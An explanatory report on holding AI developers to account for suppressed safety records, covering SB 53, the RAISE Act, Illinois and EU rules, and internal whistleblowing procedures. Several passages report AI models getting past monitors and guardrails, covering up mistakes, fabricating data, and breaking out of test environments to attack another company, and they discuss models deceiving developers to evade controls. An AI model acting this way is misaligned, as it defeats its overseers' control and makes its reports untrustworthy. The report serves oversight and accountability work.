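# Holding AI developers to account for withheld safety records: internal reporting, discipline, whistleblowing and outside pressure

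## What it means to suppress a safety record

Companies that develop advanced AI, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, test their models for dangerous abilities, monitor how the models behave in use, and record what they find. Outsiders see only a small part of this material, usually in the report a company publishes when it releases a model. A safety-relevant record is any document, log, test result or message that bears on whether an AI system is dangerous or its safeguards work. To suppress such a record is to improperly withhold, alter, destroy or misdescribe it, or to arrange that nobody makes it. The hardest part of applying this definition is deciding what counts as improper, because companies also keep much of this material secret for sound reasons.

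In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe four types of information an auditor would need from a developer. Structural information covers organisation charts and safety policies, and procedural information covers internal reports and the design of controls. Operational information includes incident records, staff interviews and internal test results. Technical information includes model evaluations, logs and code. Operational and technical records matter most for suppression because they hold the raw evidence a company uses to write its policies, risk assessments and public reports.

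Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (September 2026) relayed an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had got past monitors and guardrails, mostly in internal safety testing and with no known tangible harm. OpenAI had recently published accounts of six cases of "unexpected or concerning behavior" by its models, such as covering up mistakes and making up data.

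Safety records include warnings from staff. Two OpenAI employees e-mailed executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report reprinted by DT Next. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible. OpenAI's models later broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company takes security reports seriously and has internal channels for them.

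Different people need these records for different purposes. A manager who decides on a release needs the failure rate of the safeguards, and the directors need to know that the manager had it. An outside evaluator (an independent organisation, such as METR, that tests a developer's models or examines its records) needs the raw logs to check that rate. Regulators and courts need whatever records show who knew what, and when. Users mostly need a truthful sentence in the public report. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), users, insurers, investors and policymakers can see few details of how developers build, evaluate and safeguard their systems.

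A developer may publish no report at all on a model it never releases. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who saw a widening gap between the power of such models and human control over them. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. If that is right, the internal records of unreleased models may matter as much as those of released ones.

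### Five acts of suppression

A company can keep people from learning what a safety-relevant record would show by never making the record, or by withholding, altering, destroying, or falsely describing it. These acts leave different traces, and some are much harder to prove than others.

Suppression is hardest to prove when a company never makes the record. Cayce Savage, a former researcher on young users of Meta's virtual reality products, told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that she had explicit instructions not to study what kinds of harm children were experiencing, according to WCPO's *Whistleblowers say Meta hid harms to children on its virtual reality platforms*. No court can order a company to hand over a study that never took place, but the instruction not to do it may survive, or the company's own test plan may call for a result that is missing. Every developer has to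 choose what to test, so leaving a question untested is suppression only if someone avoided it because of what the answer might be.

Withholding a record means keeping it intact but not sharing it with someone who has a right to it. Most results of the incident investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic are not public, but this alone does not show wrongdoing without knowing whether a director, a regulator or anyone else should have received them. Withholding is the easiest of the five to repair because the record still exists.

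Alteration is harder to judge because honest review also changes documents, as when a colleague improves the record by striking out an overclaim. By contrast, six current and former Meta researchers alleged that Meta had lawyers screen, edit and sometimes veto sensitive safety research after Congress began to scrutinise the company in 2021 (The Star, *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies*, 2025). The best evidence for judging an alteration is the earlier version of the document, together with the reason someone gave for the change.

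Destroying a record rarely removes every trace of it. Jason Sattizahn, another former Meta researcher, told the same subcommittee about an order to erase evidence concerning children in Germany. In written answers published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), he cited sworn declarations from six researchers and thousands of pages of documents. Meta denies the allegations and called the hearing's central claims "nonsense", MyJoyOnline reported. Deletion can also be innocent, since most companies clear out old data on a schedule. It is suspicious when it happens outside that schedule or despite a legal hold, which is an instruction to keep records that may be needed in an investigation or lawsuit.

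A company can describe a safety record falsely without altering it or keeping it from the regulator. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then tried to pull over with the woman still underneath, dragging her more than 20 feet. Cruise's written report to the federal road safety agency left out the dragging. That same day, the company gave the agency a video that showed it, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California), but it did not correct the written account, even in a further report ten days after the crash. Giving a regulator the evidence does not clear a company that has described it wrongly.

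Complaints of this kind recur at AI companies. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the industry, has published 22 cases. It finds that the concerns in the named cases fall into two types, unsafe products and suppressed knowledge about AI risks. One of the anonymous cases is an allegation that Meta submitted a specially optimised model to benchmarks instead of the publicly available version. AIWI worked from public reports and did not ask the companies for their side, so its collection is better evidence of what insiders complain about than of how often the complaints are true.

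### Legitimate reasons for secrecy

A rule that every safety-relevant record must be public would itself cause harm. A log of successful attacks on a model's safeguards would show others how to attack them. Incident records may contain users' private conversations, and a technical report may reveal to competitors a training method that took substantial research to develop.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, lists the grounds on which developers of the largest models may redact the documents it requires them to publish. A redaction must be necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other state or federal law. The list doesn't name privacy, but the last ground covers redactions needed to comply with privacy statutes. The developer must describe the character of each redaction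 and justify it, as far as the underlying concern permits, and must keep the unredacted text for five years.

That procedure suggests a practical test that applies well beyond the documents it governs. A legitimate redaction is visible, gives a reason, and leaves an intact original that someone with authority can check later. Silent omission and deletion both fail this test. The reason also has to fit what is withheld. A trade secret claim may well justify withholding how a safeguard works, but it is much harder to see how it justifies withholding the fact that the safeguard failed.

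The most contested cases involve legal privilege, the right to keep certain communications with lawyers from regulators and courts. Privilege exists so that clients will speak frankly and lawyers can talk them out of breaking the law. Under the crime-fraud exception, the protection lapses when a client uses the advice to further a crime, a fraud or comparable misconduct. Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court applied the exception to Meta in October 2025, in her *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*. She had read four documents in which Meta researchers discussed advice from company lawyers to "remove", "block" or "limit" research on teenagers. Meta already faced lawsuits over teenagers' mental health at the time. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed the advice to obscure its liability, but expressly left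 open whether it had actually done so. She ordered Meta to produce the documents. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", as quoted in Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

Other judges have been more cautious. In June 2026 a federal magistrate judge refused to apply the exception to messages in which Meta's in-house lawyers urged changes to a slide deck, but ordered Meta to produce further versions of the deck itself, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026). The next month the D.C. Court of Appeals let Judge Williams's order stand. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had urged reversal, the court held that the order was not "clear and indisputable error", which falls short of endorsing it. The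 slide deck ruling is more useful to anyone trying to reconstruct an altered record, because Meta had to produce successive drafts even though the lawyers' advice stayed secret.

### The steps by which anyone is made to answer

Academic work on accountability usually starts from a definition by the political scientist Mark Bovens, which *Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability* (2024) reproduces. Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, and the forum can question the actor, pass judgment and perhaps impose consequences. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, holds that accountability exists only when there is an actor, a forum, standards, a process and implications. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, puts most weight on the sanction, arguing that there is no accountability without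 one and that its purpose is to change future conduct.

For a suppressed record, the actor is a developer or one of its managers, and the forum may be a board, a regulator or a court. Seven things then have to happen.

1. A duty exists to make the record, keep it, hand it over or describe it truthfully.
2. Someone notices a breach of that duty.
3. That person refers the matter to an outside authority, or makes an internal referral, which means passing it to a person or body inside the organisation with authority to investigate.
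4. An investigator gathers the evidence.
5. Someone with the authority to decide makes a finding.
6. A sanction follows.
7. The developer corrects the record, so that people who relied on the wrong version get the right one.

Cruise went through most of this. Federal regulations required it to report the crash. Investigators from the Transportation Department's inspector general and the FBI examined what it had filed, and Cruise admitted to providing a false record with intent to influence a federal investigation. In November 2024 it agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The employees it identified as responsible no longer work there, and it published the findings of its internal investigation. All this took about thirteen months from the crash, which Cruise had on video.

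A failure at any step ends the process. If the developer had no duty, it breached nothing. If people outside the company can't see the record, they won't notice that it is missing, and Kun observes that a forum can often get detailed information only with the cooperation of the agent it wants to question. People who do notice may keep quiet for fear of retaliation, which is dismissal, demotion or other harm done to someone for making a protected disclosure (a report for which the law forbids punishment). The two OpenAI employees got as far as telling executives, but by their account no new security measures followed. If a developer is fined but doesn't correct the record, users keep relying on the false version. The process starts again only if someone brings a new complaint or goes to a different authority.

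Kun draws accountability as a Markov chain, a diagram of states with a probability attached to each move from one state to the next. Suppose, generously, that each of the seven steps has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance of reaching the end is then 0.8⁷, or about 21 per cent. Making one step certain raises this only to 26 per cent, while cutting one step's chance to 10 per cent lowers it to below 3 per cent. The figures are illustrative, but they show why destroying a log is so effective. It lowers the chances of noticing, investigating and making a finding all at once.

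### Public bodies and companies

Public bodies and companies start from opposite positions on the first of those steps, the duty to disclose. Interior Department OIG's *FOIA Exemptions and Exclusions* explains that any person has a right to a US federal agency's records unless one of nine exemptions or three exclusions in the Freedom of Information Act applies. The exemptions resemble the grounds that companies invoke, such as national security, trade secrets and privilege. A company, however, may stay silent without giving a reason unless a specific duty, such as those in SB 53, requires it to speak. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), investors sued Macquarie after its shares fell 41 per cent because it had not discussed a coming limit on sulphur in shipping fuel, which threatened its oil storage business. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that a pure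 omission cannot support a private claim under the main federal rule against misleading investors, even where another regulation required disclosure. A half-truth, meaning a statement that leaves out a critical qualification, can support such a claim, and the securities regulator may still punish a pure omission. A company with bad test results is therefore often legally safer saying nothing than saying something reassuring.

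### An invented case

In this invented example, a developer has yearly revenue of 10 billion dollars. It is a large frontier developer under SB 53, which means it develops the most compute-intensive models and has yearly revenue above 500 million dollars. Before a new model's release, staff try to get past its safeguards in 60 trials and succeed in 18, or 30 per cent. The developer then states in a published report that the safeguards "performed as intended", and a manager orders staff to remove the raw logs.

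The published sentence looks false. Bad luck in the sample does not explain the result, because with 18 failures in 60 independent trials, a standard 95 per cent interval for the true failure rate runs from about 20 to 43 per cent. But the developer could fairly argue that the sentence's truth depends on what it intended. If it had decided before the tests that the safeguards should stop two attempts in three, they met the target and the sentence is literally true, though most readers would take it to mean something much better. If the target was 95 per cent, the sentence is false. The document that set the target is therefore a safety-relevant record, and an investigator would want it as much as the logs.

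The manager's order is ambiguous as well. "Remove" could mean moving the logs to a restricted archive because they contain working attacks, which would be ordinary security practice, or it could mean deleting the only evidence that contradicts the published report. The order's exact wording, its date relative to publication, and the storage system's history of what staff moved or erased would help to settle which it was.

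## Which safety records a developer must keep, file or publish

Withholding a record is improper only if someone had a right to it. Since a company may usually stay silent, anyone who suspects suppression has to find a specific rule that the developer broke. Five questions help to find it:

1. Does the law cover this developer?
2. Does it cover this kind of record?
3. Who has a right to the record: the public, a government office, or only an official who asks for it?
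4. When did the developer have to hand it over?
5. Does the law let the developer redact the part that is missing?

Asking the questions in this order saves work, because the reason for a redaction matters only if the developer had to disclose the text, and a record can't be late before its deadline. An investigator has to repeat the questions for each law, since a developer that isn't covered by one may be covered by another.

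California's SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom described it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois have since copied most of its wording.

### Which developers SB 53 covers

California law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations (individual steps of arithmetic). Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. If a company uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations on the original training run and another 3 × 10²⁵ on fine-tuning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law applies.

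Most of the act's duties relevant to the suppression of safety records fall on large frontier developers, defined as those whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds 500 million dollars. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about their models, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the act's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

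Outsiders may struggle to tell whether a developer meets the law's definitions, because they often have to rely on the developer's own account of how much computing power it used. The legislature seems to have foreseen this problem, as it told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from 2027 and to consider whether people outside the company can verify who meets them.

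### What a developer must publish

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, uses outside evaluators, responds to incidents and handles risks from models that only its own staff use. The legislature let the developer decide where to set the thresholds and which tests to run, but required it to comply with its own framework.

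A promise in the framework therefore becomes a legal duty. If a company writes that it will record the result of a certain test, a missing result may be a breach even if the law never mentions the test. The company can change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The law may reward vague frameworks, because a company that promises less has fewer duties to breach.

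The other document a developer must publish is a transparency report, due by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model. In it, a large developer must summarise the catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow the framework. It may include this in a system card, the long technical document that companies often release with a model. It does not have to publish the logs or individual trials behind the results.

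SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk narrows this duty considerably. It covers only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. Research showing that a chatbot harms individual teenagers would be relevant to safety, but this part of SB 53 would not require a developer to give it to anyone.

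To "deploy" a model means to make it available for a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Giving an outside evaluator access for testing does not count. A developer therefore does not have to issue a transparency report on a model that it keeps for its own staff, however powerful the model is.

### What a developer must file with the state

For those unreleased models, the law relies on confidential filings. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the office in writing. A developer that made no assessment would have nothing to summarise, but it would probably breach its own framework, which must describe how it assesses internal use.

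Critical safety incidents have a fixed deadline. A frontier developer must report one to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
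- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed how high these thresholds are. KQED reported that OpenAI had told its models to hack, but not to break into another company's servers. The attack is not known to have injured anyone or done a billion dollars of damage, so only the category for deception could apply. Lawyers could dispute whether breaking out of a test environment counts as deceiving the developer, and what the test was designed to bring out. But *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover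 the attack, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake.

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to amend the act to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The change would add to the list of reportable events and also make developers create records that they can now lawfully choose not to make. The deadlines above are from the act as the legislature passed it in 2025, and the state may have changed them since.

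An attack that falls outside SB 53 may still break other laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its testing of dangerous models. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) described claims of public nuisance and of "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices. Neither claim depends on SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger safeguards.

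A suppressed incident is hard to see from outside the filing system. California exempts the incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public records law and will publish only anonymised totals, once a year from January 2027. A journalist who finds no report of an incident therefore cannot tell whether the developer failed to file one. The act also says that a developer that learns more after its initial report "may" file an amended one, but does not require it to. A frontier developer that filed an honest but incomplete report could leave it uncorrected, as Cruise left its false one, without breaking the reporting rule itself.

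### Misleading statements and redactions

SB 53 also forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers may not mislead people about whether they have followed their frameworks. These bans apply to voluntary statements, such as blog posts and interviews, as well as required reports.

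The act makes an exception for a statement that was made "in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Both conditions must hold, so an executive who sincerely repeats a reassuring claim without looking at the test results may fail the second. The act does not specify whose good faith counts. If a manager hides a bad result from the colleague who writes the public report, the writer may be sincere even though the company as a whole is not. An investigator would need the messages between the manager and the writer to tell honest error from deception.

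Under SB 53, a developer must justify its redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years. This duty applies if the developer blacks out a failure rate in a transparency report, but not if it writes a summary that never contained the rate, because then it has redacted nothing. The summary may still be unlawful because it omits a required result or misleads its readers. But nothing else in SB 53 sets how long a developer must keep its raw test results.

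New York nearly required developers to keep detailed records of their tests. The version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required them to keep information on specific tests and their results for as long as a model was deployed, plus five years, in enough detail for third parties to repeat the tests (Hunton, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*). The governor signed the act that December, then signed an amendment on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendment (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) repealed the earlier text before it took effect and replaced it with something much closer to California's law.

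The abandoned rule on test records required developers to keep detailed records of successful attacks. A developer could reasonably object that these records are dangerous to store, but a restricted archive would have satisfied the rule. Without such a rule, a company can publish a summary, delete the evidence for it, and argue that it has broken no retention requirement.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

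The amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The frameworks and transparency reports it requires are identical to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and it has the same redaction rule. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. The main difference is its shorter deadline for reporting critical safety incidents. A developer has 72 hours from when it decides that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so putting off a formal decision doesn't extend the deadline.

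Illinois passed its own version as SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It requires large developers to publish the summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, so that others can check claims about models more easily. Developers must also have an independent audit every year and keep the unredacted report for as long as a model is deployed, plus five years.

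| Duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | Start of 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Office that receives filings | Office of Emergency Services | An office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; incident reports also go to the Attorney General |
| Deadline for a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours after learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
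| Deadline for imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Retention of information redacted from published documents | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years |

New York's regulator can write further rules and may consider additional reporting requirements, so the duties there could grow without a new statute. But New York and Illinois both kept California's definition of a critical safety incident, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face would raise the same doubts in either state as in California, and would raise them sooner.

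The European Union's AI Act relies more on documents that regulators can ask for. A company that provides a general-purpose model must write technical documentation covering its testing process and evaluation results, keep it up to date, and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk, document serious incidents, and report them without undue delay. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model is trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold.

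A voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. Signatories send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, and publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. They also agree to keep records of their model evaluations for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. The European system therefore gives the public less information than SB 53 does, but it is much stricter about keeping records.

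### The Midas Project's allegations against OpenAI

The duty to follow one's own framework has led to two public disputes. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the safety report released with the model. Developers have considerable freedom if they can resolve an ambiguity in their own favour on the day of release, though SB 53 would require them to justify the clarification separately if it amounted to a material change.

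In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal obligations. The framework sets out risk tiers for the four risks that the European Code singles out: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Its layout resembles a template that METR (2025) drew mainly from the Code. Both go from identifying risks to analysing them and deciding which are acceptable. OpenAI appears to have written one framework for both jurisdictions.

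Under that framework, OpenAI must assess each new model and give it a tier from one to three in each of the four categories. The Midas Project alleged in September 2026 that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI assigned no tiers in its system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, and that the cards had no sections matching those categories.

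OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk. It said the newer document explains how existing practices fit particular regulations.

That answer is stronger for some categories than for others. If OpenAI assessed cyber risk thoroughly and published the result under a different label, the missing tier may be a formal fault. The missing tier for loss of control is harder to explain this way because, as the Midas Project points out, the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of that risk. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also clearly covers a model that evades its developer's control. Harmful manipulation fits that definition much less well, so OpenAI could argue that omitting its tier breaks a promise made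 for Europe but doesn't violate a duty under Californian law.

The tiers may be missing because OpenAI assessed loss of control and left the result out, in which case it withheld a record that SB 53 required it to summarise. Or OpenAI may never have made the assessment, which would leave it with no result to publish but would mean it failed to follow its framework. The public system cards cannot show which happened, though OpenAI's internal assessment files could. Only the Attorney General can bring the civil action that would settle whether either failure was unlawful.

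### Unpublished economic research at OpenAI

To employees, an earlier dispute at OpenAI looked similar, but it involved no comparable duty. WIRED reported in December 2025 that the company had become reluctant to publish research on AI's negative economic effects, according to people familiar with the matter. An economist told colleagues in a message on resigning that the research team was caught between doing rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocacy arm. OpenAI replied that its economists do rigorous work that helps the public understand AI's effects, and that it had widened the scope of their research. Its chief strategy officer told staff that the company should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research on them.

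Suppose the staff were right and OpenAI held back a study predicting heavy job losses. SB 53 was not yet in force, but even if it had been, OpenAI would not have had to include the study in a framework, transparency report or incident report. Job losses are not among the harms the law covers, such as death, injury and property damage, and the legislature expressly excluded a fall in share value from property damage.

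The staff's complaint could still be justified by research ethics, or by any promise of independence the company had made to its researchers. The legal position might also change if OpenAI publicly denied that AI would eliminate jobs while holding a study that predicted it would. Other laws may punish such a misleading statement, but OpenAI would still have had no legal duty to disclose the study.

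### The invented case

SB 53 covers the company in the invented case because it is a large frontier developer. Whether the law covers the test depends on what the staff were trying to get the model to do. If they used the 60 trials to try to get rude jokes, the developer did not have to disclose the result to anyone. If they were trying to get help with making a biological weapon, and the framework called for the test as part of a catastrophic-risk assessment, the developer had to publish a summary of the result by the day it deployed the model.

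If the report says only that the safeguards "performed as intended" when they failed in 18 of 60 trials, it probably breaches the duty to summarise results, even if the developer had aimed to stop only two attempts in three. Whether the sentence also breaches the ban on misleading statements depends more on that target. A developer that had set it in advance could claim good faith, but it would still have to show that it was reasonable to let readers assume something better. If the target was 95 per cent, and whoever approved the sentence knew the result, the developer would find it very hard to invoke the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

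The developer can't defend the omission as a redaction, because it didn't mark a redaction or give a reason for one. It could lawfully have published the 30 per cent figure, withheld the wording of the successful attacks on grounds of public safety, and said that it was doing so. It did not have to file an incident report, because staff were testing the safeguards on purpose and nobody was hurt, so the event fits none of the four incident categories.

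The order to remove the logs is the hardest act to classify. Moving them to a secure archive breaks no rule. Even deleting them may not breach SB 53 by itself, because the logs were never part of a published document and the five-year rule does not cover them. If the developer promised in its framework to keep test records, however, deleting them would break the framework and therefore the law. A developer that signs the European Code also undertakes to keep documentation of the evaluation and its results for ten years, though not necessarily every raw log. An investigator should therefore check what the developer promised about record-keeping before deciding that the deletion was lawful.

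## Reporting a withheld record inside the company

An employee who finds that test logs have disappeared can rarely tell whether the developer had a duty to keep them, but doesn't need to know that before reporting the loss. An internal report goes to someone who has the authority to find out and may be able to stop further deletion the same day. But the company also learns what the employee knows. If the report reaches the wrong person, it alerts whoever hid the record, and much of a good reporting procedure is designed to prevent this.

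### What to write down, and what not to copy

The most useful thing an employee can bring is a note written on the day of the events it describes. It should give the record's location and version in enough detail for a stranger to find the file, when the employee last saw it, the exact words of any order to change or remove it, who heard the order, and which published statement or filing the record contradicts. It should also separate observations a witness can confirm, such as "she told us to remove the logs", from guesses, such as "she wanted to hide the failure rate".

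Copying the record itself is riskier. Safety logs may contain working attacks, users' conversations or privileged legal advice. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026) lists taking documents outside the company's IT system as misconduct "unless protected by law", and whether the law protects a particular copy is a question for a lawyer. A safer option is to note the file's hash, a short string that a program computes from the contents. Changing a single character of the file changes the hash, so an investigator who later finds a copy can tell whether it has been altered. A deleted file can't be recovered from its hash, which is a reason to report quickly.

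### From intake to closure

Whoever receives the report gives it a number and a date, stores the text unedited, and decides what kind of case it is, which can settle the outcome. OpenAI sends reports of misconduct to investigators, who gather documents and interview people. If the report is about an "AI safety concern", its compliance team checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information, and OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation. A complaint that a manager deleted test logs should go to the investigators, but if the employee describes it as a worry about weak safeguards, it may go to the compliance team instead. If the acknowledgement describes the complaint as a disagreement about model safety, that is an early sign of misrouting, and the employee should ask for a correction in writing.

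Before the report goes any further, someone has to check whether the person due to handle it ordered, approved or carried out the withholding. OpenAI promises such a check before it assigns a misconduct case. The same check is needed again at the end of the case, when the investigator takes the findings to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome and any discipline. The usual sign of a missed conflict is that the suspect knows about the report, for instance when a manager starts asking who has been talking to compliance.

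The company should issue a legal hold within hours of receiving the report, before any interviews. Engineers from another team should copy the storage and switch off automatic deletion, including of expiring chat messages, before the lawyers send the notice, because the notice could show a suspect which files to delete. Sending the notice to a whole department also reveals less about who made the report than sending it only to the three people who heard the order. OpenAI treats failing to keep records under a legal hold as misconduct, but does not list issuing a hold among its steps for handling a report. If a hold has failed, the storage system's history will probably show deletions made after the report.

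Handlers then sort cases by how much harm a delay would do. A report about a model due for release this week should go ahead of one about a retired model, and the sorting has failed if the model ships while the case is still waiting for an investigator. Legal deadlines also affect the order. OpenAI aims to update people who report misconduct within 30 days, but if the hidden record describes a critical safety incident, California gives the developer only 15 days from discovery to report it, so a handler who works to the 30-day target will miss the legal deadline.

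Some allegations should go to an independent director at once, particularly those against senior executives and those about destroyed evidence or misled regulators, because waiting for a quarterly meeting could delay them by three months. Escalation can also achieve little, as when directors learn only how many cases are open and closed, not what the complaints are about. Anyone reading the board's papers could see this.

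The reporter needs answers specific enough to check about whether a hold is in place, which team has the case, and when the next update will come. The company may have to leave out names and legal advice. Two identical updates in a row suggest that nobody is working on the case.

The handler should not close a case before writing down what the inquiry found, who decided the outcome, and whether the company has restored or corrected the record. If nobody opened the disputed files before the case closed, it was never investigated, and the access history can also show this. OpenAI says it may contact reporters 30 to 45 days after closing some kinds of case, including retaliation cases, to ask whether they need support. But the policy offers no appeal, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). A reporter who thinks the company closed the case wrongly must start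 again or go outside the company.

### SB 53's anonymous channel

California requires parts of this procedure by law. SB 53 added a Labor Code section, reproduced by FindLaw, that requires large frontier developers to provide "a reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must believe in good faith that their information indicates either a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53's transparency rules. Smaller frontier developers don't have to provide such a process.

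The developer must update the reporter every month on the status of its investigation and what it has done in response. To update an anonymous reporter, it needs a two-way messaging system, such as a website where the reporter logs in with a case number and password. It must also share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter.

If the reporter has accused an officer or director, the duty to share does not apply to that person, but the exception doesn't forbid anyone to tell them. It also covers only officers and directors, so it doesn't apply to an accused head of testing below that rank. The legislature also didn't say who should run the process if the person who normally does so is accused.

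Two overlapping laws determine which staff are protected and for which reports. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, California's general whistleblowing law already protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law, which now includes violations of SB 53. A marketing employee who disclosed that a transparency report was false would therefore be protected. Only "covered employees" under SB 53 are protected for reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. Neither provision covers contractors or outside evaluators, although developers often hire them to test models.

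The institute thinks it is unclear how many employees are covered. A court might include only the staff who handle catastrophic risks, or nearly everyone whose work touches on safety. To support the broad reading, the institute argues that any security engineer helps prevent the theft of model weights. But the definition it quotes counts theft that causes loss of property, while the enacted definition requires death or bodily injury, which weakens the argument.

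It is also unclear who can use the anonymous channel. The statute guarantees it only to covered employees, though the institute thinks that other staff can "most likely" use it to report violations of law. If a developer shuts them out, fewer people could have written a report, which makes its author easier to guess. Nothing explicitly stops the company from trying to identify the author. Good faith is enough to use the channel, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause to believe the report. An employee with a sincere but poorly supported suspicion may therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under this section if the company identifies and punishes them.

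### What five developers promise their staff

As of January 2026, AIWI credited only OpenAI, among the five developers compared here, with publishing a comprehensive whistleblowing policy. Anthropic had published a policy on reporting breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. That policy applies to employees and directors, and seemingly to research partners, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). The table combines these documents with companies' answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety (*Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, 2025).

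| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public? | Yes | Only the policy on its safety framework | Only Google's general code of conduct | No |
| Scope | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Breaches of the safety framework; private policies cover other matters | Breaches of law or the safety framework, other safety concerns, misleading statements | Breaches of law |
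| Recipient | Managers, compliance, HR, legal, security or an anonymous line | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the company's president if that officer is the subject | Includes compliance, legal, HR, directors and an outside party | Managers, HR or legal |
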